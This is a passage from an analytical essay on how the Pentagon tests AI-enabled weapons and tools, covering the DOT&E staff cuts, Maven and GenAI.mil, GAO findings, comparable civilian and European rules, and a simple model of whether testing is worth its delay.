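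The manual and the framework may both change soon. In March 2026 DOT&E announced that it would overhaul its test policy, guidance and manuals to suit faster acquisition. The CDAO has moved into the department's research and engineering office and was restructuring in 2026.

### Generative tools outside the manual

The manual does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, but DOT&E intends to add them when test procedures mature. Even so, it requires test plans to allow for hallucinations, the invented content that language models are known for. One technical reason for waiting is that methods and tools for assessing AI are still emerging, as the Department of Defense's developmental testers acknowledge on the web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*.

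The Pentagon gave its staff generative tools before those methods were ready. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a site that offers commercial language models. Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, put the number of users at 80,000 in that first month and 1.5 million by June 2026, out of a workforce of about 3.5 million, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports* (2026).

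Fortune (2026) reported that Michael told an audience AI could draft a report for Congress in five hours instead of 200. That comparison measures speed. If such a report contained 100 figures and each took ten minutes to trace to its source, checking them all would take nearly 17 hours, more than three times the five hours Michael allows for the whole job. A tester could measure how many errors staff miss by putting ten false figures into a draft and counting how many remain after they review it.

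Errors could do more harm in the Maven Smart System. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that all US combatant commands use it to analyse intelligence and operations data. Bloomberg (2026) reported in March that Maven had integrated Anthropic's language model Claude and that US forces were using Maven widely in operations against Iran. A Pentagon memo of 9 March listed rigorous testing and evaluation standards as one benefit of making Maven a formal program by the end of September. This suggests that at least some of those standards came after the system was in wide use.

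Stanley (2026) testified to the House Armed Services Committee that Maven's developers placed engineers alongside military users to study how they worked, because good computer vision was of little use to analysts switching between eight disconnected screens. That is good design practice, but nobody seems to have published how many of Maven's errors its operators catch.

The broadest policy that covers these tools is a 2021 memo with six tenets for responsible AI, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. The director of a GAO review of the tenets described the memo as short of a department instruction. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) explains that GAO surveyed ten officials for the review, each involved with a different AI project. Most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets.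 But four officials said their project's requirements did not match the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment.

Ten projects out of more than 300 are not enough to show how common these problems are, and some of the ten were at an early stage. But if an official does not know whether anyone will monitor a system, they can hardly promise its operators a warning when its performance changes.

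Few staff are available to help. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the CDAO's responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. By April the department had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its plan for responsible AI. A council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 to August 2025, partly because officials were busy writing guidance for generative AI. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but CDAO officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the restructuring.

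### The test office after the cuts

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work in combat. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its civilian positions from 126 to 30 and end its contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times (2026). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of the 126 positions were filled.

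The office later regained some of its staff, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) counts 45 civilian positions in January 2026. Cyber security positions fell from 10 to 5 and then rose to 9, but land warfare positions fell from 19 to 4 and rose only to 5. The land warfare staff would probably cover an army unit's target-recognition aid. The office also abolished a directorate whose work included emerging technologies.

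DOT&E's list of programs to oversee shrank as well, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The cuts cannot explain the whole drop, because some programs had finished testing, merged or ended, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, the number of programs per civilian position rose from about two to nearly four. Staff who assess individual programs told GAO that they had received more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped.

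An assessor who knows radar but not human factors can check that a plan for human-machine teaming exists. But if she has never designed such an experiment, she may not notice mistakes in the plan, such as asking operators how aware they felt instead of testing what they knew, or having every crew start without the AI.

Oversight is most limited for programs that use the "middle tier of acquisition", which lets the armed services field new systems faster by skipping some of the usual steps. In February 2026 DOT&E oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such programs. These programs fall outside the office's legal mandate, although Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. DOT&E staff told the auditors they worried that the services could use the route to avoid some operational tests. The services have their own test organisations and may still test the other 95 or so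 programs well, but DOT&E does not independently judge those tests.

GAO found an increased risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings, but it did not identify a case in which this had happened. This is only mildly reassuring, because the office that would have documented the shortcomings has shrunk.

Hegseth's reasons were cost and speed. He projected savings of $300 million a year and wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that went beyond legal requirements and slowed the delivery of weapons. In November 2025 he summarized the wider policy: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

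Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging" and warned that the remaining staff might be unable to oversee critical programs. In a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, lawmakers complained that Hegseth had refused to give Congress the review or any analysis behind the estimated savings. A 2026 spending law also required DOT&E to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but the office had not done so by May. Without the review or the report, outsiders can't check whether the functions DOT&E lost were redundant.

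### What the test reports show about operators

DOT&E's annual report for fiscal 2025 lists deficient human-system integration among the common problems that testing found in new weapons, along with immature software, poor reliability, and insufficient training and manuals. Its summary doesn't give the number of systems with each problem or separate AI-enabled systems from the rest, so the finding doesn't show whether opacity causes the integration problems.

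The same report gives figures for suitability, which includes reliability, safety and training. DOT&E judged 3 of 13 systems (23%) suitable in fiscal 2025, compared with 77 of 159 (48%) over the previous nine years. With only 13 systems, the drop may be due to chance or to which systems were judged that year. DOT&E could not reach a full verdict in 10 of its 28 system reports because early testing had not produced enough data. Among the 26 systems whose testing it rated, it found the testing adequate for 16, partly adequate for 6 and inadequate for 4, proportions similar to those of earlier years.

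DOT&E made human-system integration a priority for the coming year, because extensive use of AI makes it more important to know about operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. It added that surveys are often the only way to evaluate these. Surveys alone might show that crews felt comfortable without showing which errors they missed.

Such findings are now harder for the public to obtain. On 30 July 2026 DOT&E's director, Amy Henninger, restricted 25 years of unclassified annual reports to people with a military access card, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into profiles of American weaknesses. That concern is reasonable, since a list of the conditions in which an aid fails would help an enemy as much as an operator. But DOT&E already wrote classified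 reports for sensitive findings, and the public versions helped Congress and voters see which problems remained unsolved.

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, argues that the restriction breaks two laws, one requiring an annual report that needs no safeguarding and another requiring the department to post such reports online. On 17 August, anyone who knew the exact addresses could still open many of the files on the department's website, and POGO has published copies. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation in a letter (Military Times, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). In the letter, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), they link the restriction to the staff cuts and argue that the two together put service members at risk.

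### Rules in medicine, aviation and Europe

American guidance on medical devices comes closest to describing a test with real users. In *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the Food and Drug Administration recommends that manufacturers have at least 15 people from each user group try the final design under realistic conditions. These people should attempt the critical tasks, in which a mistake could cause serious harm. The guidance is not binding, but manufacturers have a legal duty to validate that a device suits its intended use.

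Fifteen people are enough to find most common problems. If a fault affects one user in five, the chance that at least one of the 15 will encounter it is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96%. For a fault that affects one user in 20, the chance is only 54%. Fifteen people are far too few to measure a catch rate precisely. If each person saw one seeded error and nine caught it, the catch rate would be 60%, with a margin of error of about ±25 percentage points. The guidance is chiefly concerned with mistakes in using a device, such as misreading a dose. Unless the manufacturer counts checking the software as a critical task, the test won't cover whether a radiologist notices a tumour that the software missed.

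The European Union's AI Act sets more explicit duties on human oversight. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the systems. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act also requires providers to test high-risk systems, but it makes testing in real-world conditions optional and does not expressly require a trial in which users try to catch the system's errors. A provider could therefore supply a stop button and a warning about automation bias without measuring whether either works.

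According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, including these duties. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. As adopted in 2024, the Act also required providers and users of AI to ensure, from February 2025, that their staff had enough AI literacy. The European Commission later proposed weakening this requirement. The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military purposes.

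European certification rules require manufacturers of large aeroplanes to show that trained crews can use the cockpit equipment safely. Accepted ways to show this include tests with pilots, analysis and comparison with earlier designs. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed detailed guidance on the trustworthiness of AI that covers human factors as well as the model, but the proposal does not oblige anyone to test. Rules that require tests with pilots also have to specify realistic failures, because manufacturers could otherwise simulate one isolated fault, as Boeing did for the 737 MAX.

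The British Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI from November 2024, binds the ministry's staff but is not a law. It implements five ethical principles from 2022, one of which is that the relevant people must appropriately understand AI-enabled systems and their outputs. Testing these people is the best way to establish that they do, but the principle does not require a test. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report by the ministry's senior officers for responsible AI, covers the ministry's progress since 2024 in putting this policy into practice.

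### Is testing worth the delay?

Hegseth's case for speed deserves a serious answer, because people can die while a useful system waits for approval. Whether a test is worth its delay depends on what the system would do in the meantime and how long a fault would otherwise stay hidden. Suppose a test delays an aid by *d* months, and the aid would prevent *b* serious mistakes a month. There is a probability *q* that it has a fault which the test would reveal. Without the test, the fault would cause *h* extra mistakes a month for *t* months before anyone noticed and corrected it. If the developer can fix the fault quickly once it is known, the test prevents more mistakes than its delay costs when

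*qht* > *bd*

Suppose an aid would prevent three mistakes a month, and testing it would delay its use by two months. The delay would lead to six mistakes that the aid would have prevented. If there is a 20% chance that the aid has a fault that causes five extra mistakes a month, and crews would take a year to notice it, the test prevents 0.2 × 5 × 12 = 12 mistakes on average and is clearly worthwhile. If crews would notice the fault within three months, the test prevents only three on average, and the unit would do better to field the aid at once. The test breaks even if crews would take six months to notice the fault.

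Hegseth's argument is therefore strongest for equipment whose faults are obvious in use, such as a radio that cuts out. It is weakest when *t* may be very long, as with a target-recognition aid whose operators never hear which labels were wrong, or a minesweeper's report that a channel is clear. In such cases, faster fielding leaves the operator to discover the fault during a mission rather than moving the risk from the battlefield to the program office.

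Testing need not delay the whole system either. A unit could use the aid at a slow pace, with a person examining every image, while other crews take part in the test. Each crew in the invented trial needed 14 hours of missions with the aid, far less than the months a developer may spend on the model. Designing the test, finding realistic errors and analysing the results take longer, but testers can do much of that before the software is finished.

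Operational tests revealed some of the Patriot missile system's problems before 2003, but the Army did not act on them in time. Tests protect crews only if someone with authority has to respond to the results. This is a reason to keep the people who evaluate a system independent of those who want to field it.

The argument that untested human oversight is only nominal is strongest when an organisation relies on the operator to make a system safe. The Pentagon wants its people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that this requires a robust understanding of a system's operating boundaries, through development, testing and training. Requiring a human check without evidence that the human catches errors repeats the mistake of Patriot's developers, who treated having a person at the console as sufficient.

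An organisation may have good reason to field a system whose operators catch few of its errors, if the system is much more accurate than they are. The system's accuracy is then the safeguard, so the organisation should base its approval on tests of the model. It should not record an operator's click as a check, or blame operators for errors that it had no evidence they could catch.
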